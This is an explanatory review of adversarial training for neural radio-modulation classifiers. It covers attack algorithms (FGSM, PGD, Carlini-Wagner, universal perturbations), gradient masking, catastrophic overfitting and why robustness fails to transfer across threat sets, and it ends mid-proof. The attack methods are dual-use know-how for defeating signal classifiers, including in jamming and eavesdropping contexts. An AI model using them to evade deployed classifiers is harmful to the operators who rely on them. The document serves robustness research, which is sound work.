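# Adversarial training for radio signal classifiers and its failure to generalise to unseen attacks

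## Radio signal classifiers, adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to mislead. Engineers alter the training inputs as an attacker would and train the network to give the right answer anyway. The method comes from image recognition. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, brought it to networks that identify the type of a received radio signal, and it has since become the usual defence there. However, a network trained this way often fails against attacks that were not in its training. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, give this known weakness as their reason for looking further.

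### What a modulation classifier does

A transmitter sends information by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a sine wave called the carrier. The rule for varying it is called modulation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) holds the carrier at one of two opposite phases for a short interval, called a symbol, so each symbol carries one bit. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four phases and carries two bits per symbol. 16QAM, a form of quadrature amplitude modulation, uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase and carries four bits per symbol. Modulation classification means identifying a transmitter's modulation from the received samples alone.

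The samples come in pairs, called in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q). To produce them, a receiver multiplies the incoming voltage by a cosine at the carrier frequency and separately by a sine, filters both products and samples them at regular intervals. At each instant, the signal's amplitude is $\sqrt{I^2+Q^2}$ and its phase is the angle of the point $(I,Q)$. A plot of I against Q at the symbol times is called a constellation. Clean BPSK gives two dots and clean 16QAM gives a four-by-four grid. Real received signals are messier, and O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, list the causes: the oscillators in the transmitter and receiver drift apart, which makes the constellation rotate; reflections off buildings and vehicles arrive late and overlap; and thermal noise scatters the points.

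Spectrum monitors identify a signal's modulation to learn what kind of transmitter is nearby. A radio that borrows idle frequencies has to recognise their licensed users and avoid interfering with them. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, also list regulatory enforcement and fault diagnosis as uses. Lin, Zhao and colleagues, in *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition*, mention electronic warfare, where knowing the modulation of an enemy signal helps an operator choose how to jam it. An eavesdropper also needs to know the modulation before extracting the data. Transmitters that want to avoid jamming or eavesdropping therefore have a motive to defeat the classifier.

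A maximum-likelihood test identifies a signal's modulation by computing how probable the received samples are under each candidate. The test is optimal if the receiver knows how the channel distorts signals, but Maroto and colleagues note that the exact computation is infeasible and the channel is usually unknown. Engineers long relied instead on hand-designed statistics of the signal. In 2016, O'Shea and colleagues replaced these statistics with a convolutional neural network that takes the raw I/Q samples as a two-row array, scores each modulation and picks the one with the highest score. The network matched the best hand-designed systems at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) 2.5 to 5 dB lower on weak signals and performed about as well as they did on strong ones.

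### The two public datasets

Most published experiments on attacking and defending these networks use one of two datasets that the company DeepSig distributes.

RML2016.10a contains 220,000 simulated signals in 11 modulations, eight digital and three analogue. Each signal is a 2 × 128 array of 128 I samples and 128 Q samples. The SNR runs from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. O'Shea and West made the signals with GNU Radio, an open-source signal-processing toolkit. They fed the works of Shakespeare to the digital modulators and a podcast episode to the analogue ones, then passed the modulated signals through simulated clock drift, frequency drift, fading and noise.

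RML2018.01a is larger and harder, with over 2.5 million signals in 24 modulations, each a 2 × 1024 array, at SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. The additions include dense constellations such as 256QAM, which even a good classifier confuses with similar modulations. O'Shea, Roy and Clancy built the dataset for *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2017), using simulated channels and laboratory recordings of transmissions between two software radios. Their best network reached about 95% accuracy on simulated signals at high SNR, and 95.6% when they trained and tested it on the recordings.

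Half of the SNR levels in RML2016.10a are below 0 dB, where the noise is stronger than the signal, so accuracy averaged over the whole set is far lower than accuracy on signals at 0 dB and above. The classes also overlap, because during silences in the podcast two of the analogue modulations leave only a carrier tone and look the same. Maroto and colleagues also report a generation error that filled one of these two classes, AM-DSB, with Gaussian noise. No classifier can reach 100% accuracy on such data, even without an attack.

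Both datasets may represent real radio traffic poorly. In *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, Boegner, Gulati and colleagues judge that existing datasets have too little variety of signals and channel effects to show how a classifier would perform in the field. DeepSig itself offers the files for historical and educational use, without support, and advises researchers to make new datasets from real data.

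### Perturbations and their power

A perturbation is a small signal $\delta$ that an attacker adds to the input $x$ to change the classifier's answer. The sum $x+\delta$ is called an adversarial example. Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single number in the input. The $\ell_2$ norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the perturbation's energy, which is the sum of the squared changes. A threat set is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use, usually all those whose norm is below a limit $\varepsilon$.

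Radio engineers think in power ratios, and most of them therefore state the limit as a signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR):

$$\text{SPR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{perturbation}}}\ \text{dB}.$$

A higher SPR means a weaker attack. An SPR of 20 dB gives a power ratio of $10^{20/10} = 100$, so the perturbation has one hundredth of the signal's power. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of power, so the perturbation has one tenth of the signal's amplitude.

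| SPR | Perturbation power, relative to signal | Perturbation amplitude, relative to signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 1/10 | 0.32 |
| 15 dB | 1/32 | 0.18 |
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 0.10 |
| 25 dB | 1/316 | 0.056 |

The signal-to-perturbation ratio can also be compared between experiments that scale their signals differently, whereas $\varepsilon$ is hard to compare unless both experiments state their scaling. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) calculates the $\varepsilon$ that corresponds to a given ratio when every I and Q value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. For signals with an average energy of 1 per symbol and eight samples per symbol, a ratio of 10 dB gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.079$. O'Shea and West instead scale each stored signal to a total energy of 1, so 10 dB gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{0.1/256} \approx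 0.020$.

An image perturbation is imperceptible if people can't see it. For radio, the nearest equivalent to this standard is the noise floor. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation at 20 dB SPR has a tenth of the power of the noise already in the signal.

### How attack algorithms find a perturbation

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights $\theta$ and its loss $L(\theta,x,y)$. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ for input $x$ a low score. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, but the attacker raises it by changing only the input.

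The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in one step. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear: $L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \approx L(\theta,x,y) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$. If no number in the input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the linear term is largest when every number changes by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that its own gradient points:

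$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Each change is tiny, but they all shift the output in the same direction. For a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output changes by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. Flowers and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained three versions of a radio signal classifier that differed only in input length (128, 256 or 512 samples). The longest input gave the best accuracy when the perturbation was very weak, but the worst once the perturbation was stronger than about 15 dB SPR.

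Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the same reasoning gives $\delta = \varepsilon\,\nabla_x L/\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, which keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a similar variant for images that uses the raw gradient instead of its sign, and notes that this allows larger local changes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh after each:

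$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the threat set, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, projection clips each number to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For an $\ell_2$ limit, it shrinks any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$. PGD usually finds a higher loss than FGSM because the loss is not linear over the whole region, but it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for every step. The attacker can also start from a random point in $S$ and repeat the search from several starts.

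Other attacks in the radio literature vary the search or the goal:

- The momentum iterative method keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum, which steadies the search and helps it out of poor local maxima.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising $\|\delta\|_2^2$ plus a penalty that falls as a wrong class overtakes the right one.
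- DeepFool has the same goal but treats the classifier as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks, among them two PGD variants that set their own step sizes and one search that needs no gradients, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail.
- A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that the attacker computes once and adds to many different inputs.

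The Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks have no built-in limit on perturbation size, so their success rates mean little unless the tester caps that size or reports it.

### The first attacks on a radio classifier

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, were the first to try adversarial attacks on radio signal classifiers. They attacked an undefended VT-CNN2, the small convolutional network that came with the RML2016.10a dataset.

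In the white-box version, they took each signal and computed, for each of the 11 classes, the gradient direction that would raise that class's score. They used bisection to find the shortest step in each direction that changed the network's prediction, then kept the shortest of these steps. At the three SNRs they plotted, a perturbation about as strong as the noise made the network misclassify every signal. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still cut its accuracy considerably.

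That attacker has to know the signal before it arrives. Sadeghi and Larsson removed this requirement with a universal perturbation. They computed the normalised loss gradient for each signal in a sample, stacked the gradients in a matrix and took its first principal component, the direction that accounts for most of their variation. With 50 signals this took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −10 dB (10 dB SPR), the universal perturbation halved the network's accuracy, while Gaussian noise of the same power did much less harm. The attacker also did not need access to the target network, VT-CNN2. A perturbation computed on a substitute model, a fully connected network with a quite different design, did about as much damage as one computed on VT-CNN2, even after a random shift in time.

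These results started the field, but the experiments favoured the attacker. A perturbation with one tenth of the signal's power is fairly strong. The experimenters added every perturbation in software at the classifier's input, so no radio channel distorted it, and Flowers and colleagues point out that the attacker with the substitute model still had the target's training data. Their own FGSM attack, also applied directly to the input, brought a similar network below random guessing at 10 dB SPR. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to have the same effect.

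### Adversarial training

Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace adversarial training to experiments that mixed adversarial examples into the training data of image networks. FGSM made these examples quick enough to compute for the method to be practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image network on a loss that weighted the clean input and its FGSM version equally, recomputing the FGSM version throughout training. On handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size as a control, the error rate stayed between 86% and 90%, because random noise almost never points in a direction that substantially increases the loss. However, the test used the same attack as the training, and networks trained this way remain vulnerable to multi-step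 attacks.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation in $S$ that increases the loss most for fixed weights. The defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Ordinary training is the special case in which $S$ contains only $\delta=0$. If the true inner maximum is low enough for a given signal, no perturbation in $S$ can make the classifier mislabel it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. The formula does not include perturbations outside $S$.

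In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack algorithm. Mądry and colleagues argued for PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find perturbations with much higher loss within the same set. Their experiments used two image datasets, and they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

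One training step on a QPSK signal goes as follows.

1. Take the signal $x$ with its label $y$ = QPSK and hold the weights $\theta$ fixed.
2. Start from $\delta=0$ or a random point in $S$. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input samples, move $\delta$ along it and project back into $S$. Repeat $K$ times.
3. Feed $x+\delta$ to the network and compute the loss against the original label, QPSK.
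4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, treating $\delta$ as a constant, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
5. Throw $\delta$ away. When the same signal comes up again the weights will have changed, and the trainer has to compute a new perturbation.

In practice, training does this for a batch of signals at once. With $K=7$, as in *SafeAMC*, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. The procedure also assumes that QPSK is still the correct label after the perturbation. At 20 dB SPR, this assumption is safe for QPSK, which has four well-separated constellation points, but less safe for 64QAM because its points lie close together.

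Some experimenters skip the fifth step. They compute adversarial examples once, usually against a network with ordinary training, add them to the dataset with correct labels, and train a new network on the enlarged set. This takes far less computation and is also called "adversarial training". Owfi and colleagues define the term as augmenting the training dataset with adversarial examples, which would fit either procedure. A fixed set of examples teaches the new network to resist perturbations that fooled the old one, but the new network has different weights and gradients, and the experimenter never searches for its weaknesses during training. A fresh white-box attack can exploit those weaknesses, even with the same algorithm that produced the training examples. Recomputing the examples means the trainer searches for the current network's weaknesses at every step, so a failure under the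 same algorithm and limit needs another explanation, such as too little training data.

### Five ways in which an attack can be unseen

Researchers report clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed signals that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share of signals it classifies correctly under a stated attack. "Unseen attack" is a looser term that can mean any of five things.

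1. **New algorithm, same threat set.** The trainer used FGSM with a limit $\varepsilon$, and the tester uses PGD with the same norm and the same $\varepsilon$. The perturbations that PGD finds were all allowed during training; FGSM just did not find them. A universal perturbation within the limit belongs here too.
2. **Greater strength.** The norm is the same and the limit is larger. A network trained at 20 dB SPR and tested at 15 dB faces perturbations with about three times the power.
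3. **Different threat set.** The shape of the allowed region changes, for example from an $\ell_\infty$ limit to an $\ell_2$ limit. An $\ell_2$ attacker can put most of the energy into a few samples, which an $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids, even when the total power is equal.
4. **Different source model.** The attacker computes the perturbation on some network other than the one under attack. In a black-box attack, one without knowledge of the target, this is the normal case: Lin and colleagues had the target label a small set of signals, trained a substitute model on those labels, and attacked the substitute.
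5. **Different channel or generator.** The perturbation reaches the classifier through a radio channel that was absent in training, or it comes from a generator, a separate network that the attacker has trained to produce perturbations. Flowers and colleagues distinguish an attacker with direct access to the classifier's input from a transmitter that adds the perturbation to its own signal, and both from a second transmitter that sends it separately and cannot easily synchronise with the first.

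If robust accuracy collapses under a new algorithm within the same threat set, adversarial training has not achieved its objective. A collapse under a stronger attack or a different threat set can happen even if training worked perfectly, because the min-max objective covers only perturbations in the training threat set. A different source model usually makes the attacker's task harder, so good accuracy against perturbations from a substitute model is weak evidence of robustness. On MNIST digits, for example, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the original network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples generated from itself, but 40.9% of those generated from the adversarially trained network.

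A new channel can lower accuracy even with no attacker present. The 2017 network of O'Shea and colleagues lost about seven percentage points of accuracy when they trained it on simulated signals and tested it on laboratory recordings. So an experimenter who changes the channel and reports only robust accuracy cannot tell how much of the loss is due to the perturbation.

Published comparisons often change several of these factors at once. The standard example of poor generalisation, also used by Owfi and colleagues, is a network that is trained on FGSM examples but misclassifies Carlini-Wagner examples. In their usual forms, FGSM works under an $\ell_\infty$ limit and Carlini-Wagner minimises an $\ell_2$ norm with no limit, so the algorithm, the threat set and possibly the strength all differ between training and test. To find out which difference causes the failure, a tester would have to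 hold the norm and the SPR fixed and change only the algorithm.

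## Theory of why robustness to one attack need not carry over

When a network trained on FGSM examples misclassifies Carlini-Wagner examples, there are at least four possible causes. The experimenter may have computed the training examples against an earlier network, whose weaknesses differ from those of the new one. One-step training may have distorted the gradient that FGSM relies on and left the network as vulnerable as before. The test attack may use a threat set of a different shape, which the training objective did not include. Or the data may not allow any classifier to resist both attacks. The first two causes mean that the trainer has not solved the min-max problem, and better training can fix them. The other two remain even with an exact solution.

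### Stale examples

Suppose an experimenter computes one perturbation $\delta_0$ for a signal $x$ by attacking network A, then trains network B to classify $x+\delta_0$ correctly. For a small perturbation, B's loss changes by about $\delta_0^{\top}g$, where $g$ is the gradient of B's loss at $x$, and training reduces this change. If the signal has 256 numbers (128 I and 128 Q), this constrains one linear combination of the 256 entries of $g$. A new FGSM attack on B raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the constraint does not limit this sum.

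For example, let $\delta_0$ add $\varepsilon$ to every sample, and let $g$ have 128 entries equal to $c$ and 128 equal to $-c$. The stored perturbation then has no effect on B because its contributions cancel. A fresh perturbation matches the sign of each entry of $g$ and raises the loss by $256\,\varepsilon c$. Real training sets contain many signals, which together constrain B more than a single signal does.

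Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested retraining on adversarial images using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. DeepFool fooled their original network on 99% of images. They added 50,000 correctly labelled DeepFool images to the 50,000 training photographs and retrained. The new network classified 90% of stored DeepFool test images correctly, but a fresh DeepFool attack still fooled it 99% of the time. The corresponding figures for the Carlini-Wagner attack were 91% and 99%. Thakur and colleagues attribute the fresh attacks' success to the attacker's access to the retrained network's gradients.

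The 99% fooling rate is hard to interpret on its own because neither attack has a size limit, so the fresh perturbations may have had to be larger to succeed. The gap between stored and fresh examples on the same network is better evidence. Thakur and colleagues also tested universal perturbations from a generator with a fixed $\ell_\infty$ limit. Retraining did help against these, cutting the fooling rate from 82% to 13%. This may be because an attacker who has to use one pattern for every image has much less room to adapt.

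Recomputing the adversarial examples at every training step fixes this, but the perturbations then depend on the weights being trained. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the perturbations less effective.

### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training minimises the loss at the point that FGSM reaches, $x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}$, and hopes that this is close to the worst point in the threat set $S$. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a flexible network can reach a low value in two very different ways. In the intended solution, the loss is low everywhere in $S$:

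$$L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\approx\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;0.$$

In the degenerate solution, only the attack has become weak:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Suppose the input $x$ is one-dimensional and the loss rises steadily to the right, so that the worst perturbation is $+\varepsilon$. If training puts a tiny ripple in the loss around $x$, the gradient at $x$ can point left. FGSM uses only that gradient, so it moves to $-\varepsilon$, where the loss is low, even though the loss at $+\varepsilon$ is still high. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the gradient at the input no longer indicates where the loss is high.

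Tramèr and colleagues found the ripple in Inception v3, a large image network that another group had trained against a one-step attack. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on an ordinarily trained Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the two were nearly at right angles. The gradient's average norm was larger after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), so the one-step attack was weaker because of the gradient's direction, not because the gradient had vanished.

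A tester can detect gradient masking by comparing white-box attacks with transferred ones. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one without it. But one-step perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network gave an error rate of 26.6%, while those computed on a different, undefended network gave 36.3%. When a transferred attack beats the white-box attack, the white-box result does not measure robustness. The one-step attack also became much stronger when a small random step, enough to move the input out of the ripple in the loss surface, was added before the gradient computation.

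Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, because the network being trained cannot weaken these perturbations. They proved, stated informally, that a network that resists the fixed sources has bounded error against a future black-box attacker if the attacker is not much stronger on average than those sources. Mądry and colleagues object that white-box PGD still reliably defeats such networks. Both claims can be true, because perturbations from fixed networks avoid masking but go stale in the way just described.

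In 2020 the subject changed, because FGSM training turned out to work sometimes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 of the pixel range and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. Only the starting point and the step size of the training attack differed:

| Start of the FGSM step | Step size | Accuracy under PGD |
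|---|---|---|
| the clean image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| a random point in the threat set | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| a random point in the threat set | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| a random point in the threat set | 16/255 | 0.00% |

Training did work for a time before it produced the zeros. When Wong and colleagues stopped the run with the clean starting point early, the network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD. At some point in training, this robustness disappears abruptly and almost completely, while the network still resists FGSM. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Their explanation was that FGSM from a clean start moves every pixel by exactly $\pm\varepsilon$ or not at all, so the network is never trained on the perturbations in between, and that a random start supplies them.

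Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested that explanation, and it failed. They trained with PGD but pushed every finished perturbation to a corner of the threat set, so that each pixel changed by exactly $\pm\varepsilon$. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the final perturbation. FGSM is exact only where the loss is linear, and the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with $\|\delta\|_2^2$. With the settings that Wong and colleagues recommend, the perturbation is about as long as an ordinary FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with that step and no randomness did equally well (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping).

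The collapse can be tracked with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at $x$ and the gradient at a random point of the threat set around $x$. It equals 1 where the loss is linear. In one FGSM training run, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The same collapse occurred in a network with one layer and four filters, so network size is not the cause. One of those filters had turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise, and deleting it raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

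Whether adversarial training collapses depends heavily on perturbation strength. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found little difference between the training methods on CIFAR-10 at strengths up to 6/255. FGSM training with a random start worked at 9/255 but collapsed at 10/255, and even two-step PGD training collapsed at some larger limit. FGSM training that works for a radio classifier at 20 dB SPR may therefore still collapse at 10 dB, where the perturbation is stronger.

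Later work examines what the network uses instead of robust features, and why training does not correct the problem. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and produces a narrow range of patterns, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a comparison with backdoors, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data that later switches the output. After a collapse, the paper's CIFAR-10 network classified 76.6% of FGSM examples correctly and none of the PGD, Carlini-Wagner or AutoAttack examples. On the training data it did at least as well with the FGSM perturbation as without, which is consistent with the perturbation containing information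 about the label. Retraining on clean images relieved the problem only temporarily. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse, the network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during an FGSM training run. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line through weight space, from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along this line, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Because the loss is nearly flat, gradient descent barely pulls the weights back. This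 fits the loss of linearity that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw and explains why it persists. It also suggests resetting the weights to their running average when robustness drops. *SORA* (2026) reviews other repairs, which add noise to the training attack or adapt its step size.

In Pan's measurements, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% after the collapse, although a ten-step attack broke the network. An experimenter who trains with FGSM and tests with a few steps of PGD could therefore record a collapse as a success.

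### What training on PGD covers

If one-step attacks cause the trouble, training against a stronger attack should avoid it, and Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD is as strong as an attack based on gradients needs to be. When they restarted PGD from random points, the loss values clustered tightly, but the perturbations were far apart, with angles close to 90° between them. The threat set evidently contains many different perturbations that are about equally bad. From this, Mądry and colleagues infer that a network which resists PGD will resist any other attack that uses only gradients.

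They checked this by running PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit as in training. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate against this attack and 45.8% accurate against ordinary PGD. The usual Carlini-Wagner attack would have changed the threat set as well as the loss.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a verification program, rather than a gradient search, to find the true smallest adversarial perturbations for a small network. PGD training raised their average size from 0.039 to 0.165. On both the ordinary and the PGD-trained network, the true minimum was 12% below what the Carlini-Wagner attack had found. If training had only masked the gradients, this gap would have widened. However, PGD training reduced the minimum for several individual inputs.

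Of the five senses of "unseen", the argument covers a new algorithm with the same threat set, as long as the algorithm uses gradients. It also covers perturbations from another source model, universal perturbations and the output of a generator, as long as they stay within the limit, because none of these can do more harm than the worst perturbation for the target within that limit. It does not cover greater strength, a different threat set, or a new radio channel, which alters the signals as well as the perturbation. Even within the threat set the argument is a conjecture, and an experimenter would have to repeat the restarts on a radio network to test it there.

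PGD training can itself cause gradient masking against attacks outside the threat set. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST digits with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. Its first layer had learnt to threshold pixel values at 0.3 and 0.7. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of at most 0.3 never carries one across a threshold. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can cross it by changing a few pixels by more than 0.3. But the gradient through the thresholding filter is zero for a background pixel at 0, so PGD has no gradient to indicate which pixels to change. Gradient-free attacks found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. I/Q samples do not cluster at two values, so thresholding would probably work less well on them. Still, testing a network in a new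 norm with only gradient-based attacks can make it look more robust than it is.

### Threat sets of different shapes

Even without masking, a mismatch between the attacker's and trainer's norms can undo the training, even if both find the exact worst perturbation. This can be shown with a linear classifier, where the worst perturbation is easy to find.

Take a classifier with two classes, $y=\pm1$, that computes $w^{\top}x+b$ from the 256 numbers of an RML2016.10a signal and decides by the sign. Its margin, $y(w^{\top}x+b)$, is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation changes the margin by $y\,w^{\top}\delta$. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit $e$ does best to move every number by $e$ against the sign of its weight, and the margin falls by

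$$e\sum_i|w_i| = e\,\|w\|_1.$$

The energy of this perturbation is $256e^2$. An $\ell_2$ attacker with the same maximum energy is limited to perturbations of $\ell_2$ norm at most $\sqrt{256e^2}=16e$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the attacker's best choice is a perturbation parallel to $w$, which reduces the margin by $16e\,\|w\|_2$.

Two classifiers can both have $\|w\|_1=1$ even if one spreads its weight evenly, with $|w_i|=1/256$ for every input, and the other puts all of it on a single input.

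| Weights | $\Vert w\Vert_1$ | $\Vert w\Vert_2$ | Margin lost, $\ell_\infty$ limit $e$ | Margin lost, $\ell_2$ limit $16e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 256 inputs | 1 | 1/16 | $e$ | $e$ |
| On one input | 1 | 1 | $e$ | $16e$ |

If the two classifiers have the same margins on clean signals, they have the same loss under $\ell_\infty$ training, so training does not favour either, even though one is sixteen times worse against the $\ell_2$ attacker.

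Suppose a radio signal has a total energy of 1 and both attackers work at 20 dB SPR. The $\ell_2$ limit is then 0.1 and $e$ is 0.00625. A typical I or Q value has magnitude 0.0625. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change each value by a tenth of that, while the $\ell_2$ attacker can concentrate its whole perturbation in one value and change it by 1.6 times its typical size. Reporting only the SPR would make the two attacks appear equally strong.

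Every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_\infty\le e$ also satisfies $\|\delta\|_2\le16e$, so a network that resists the whole $\ell_2$ set also resists the whole $\ell_\infty$ set. But perfect $\ell_\infty$ robustness guarantees robustness only to $\ell_2$ perturbations of length up to $e$. Their maximum energy is 1/256 of the maximum in the full $\ell_2$ set, or 24 dB lower. A network with perfect $\ell_\infty$ robustness at 20 dB SPR is therefore guaranteed to be robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations only at 44 dB. For the longer signals of RML2018.01a, with 2,048 numbers each, the difference is 33 dB.

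These are worst cases. No useful modulation classifier relies on a single sample, and a trained network may well end up closer to the spread-out case, because the data also influence the weights. Experiments are needed to show how much robustness carries over in practice. In this example, adding the $\ell_2$ attack to the training would help, because the objective would then favour the spread-out weights, which do well under both attacks.

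### Features that cannot serve both threat sets

For some data that remedy does not exist. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Given the label, the features are independent:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases},\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

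Here $p_0$ is at least one half and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Each weak feature gives almost no information about the label, because its mean $\pm\eta$ is small compared with its standard deviation of 1. But the sum of all $d$ weak features is informative. It has mean $y\alpha\sqrt d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt d$, so its sign matches the label with probability $\Phi(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

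The theorem concerns two attackers, one with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $2\eta$ and the other with an $\ell_1$ limit of 2. It states that for every classifier, linear or not, the average of its error rates against the two is at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers $+1$ also has an average error rate of 1/2.

The proof needs only one perturbation from each set.

1. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker adds $-2y\eta$ to every weak feature and leaves $x_0$ alone. The weak features now have mean $-y\eta$, exactly as if the label were $-y$.
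2. The $\ell_1$ attacker adds $-2x_0$ to the strong feature, which reverses its sign, and leaves the weak ones alone. Since $|x_0|=1$, this costs exactly 2.
3. Take a signal with label $+1$ after the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Its strong feature points to $+1$ and its weak features to $-1$. Take a signal with label $-1$ after the $\ell_1$ attack. Its strong feature, now reversed, points to $+1$, and its weak features to $-1$. The two cases have the same probability distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, but the correct answers are opposite.
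4. Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ on this distribution, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it answers $+1$ on the mirror image. Its accuracy is $\tfrac12(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+})$ under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and $\tfrac12(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-})$ under the $\ell_1$ attack. The two add up to 1.

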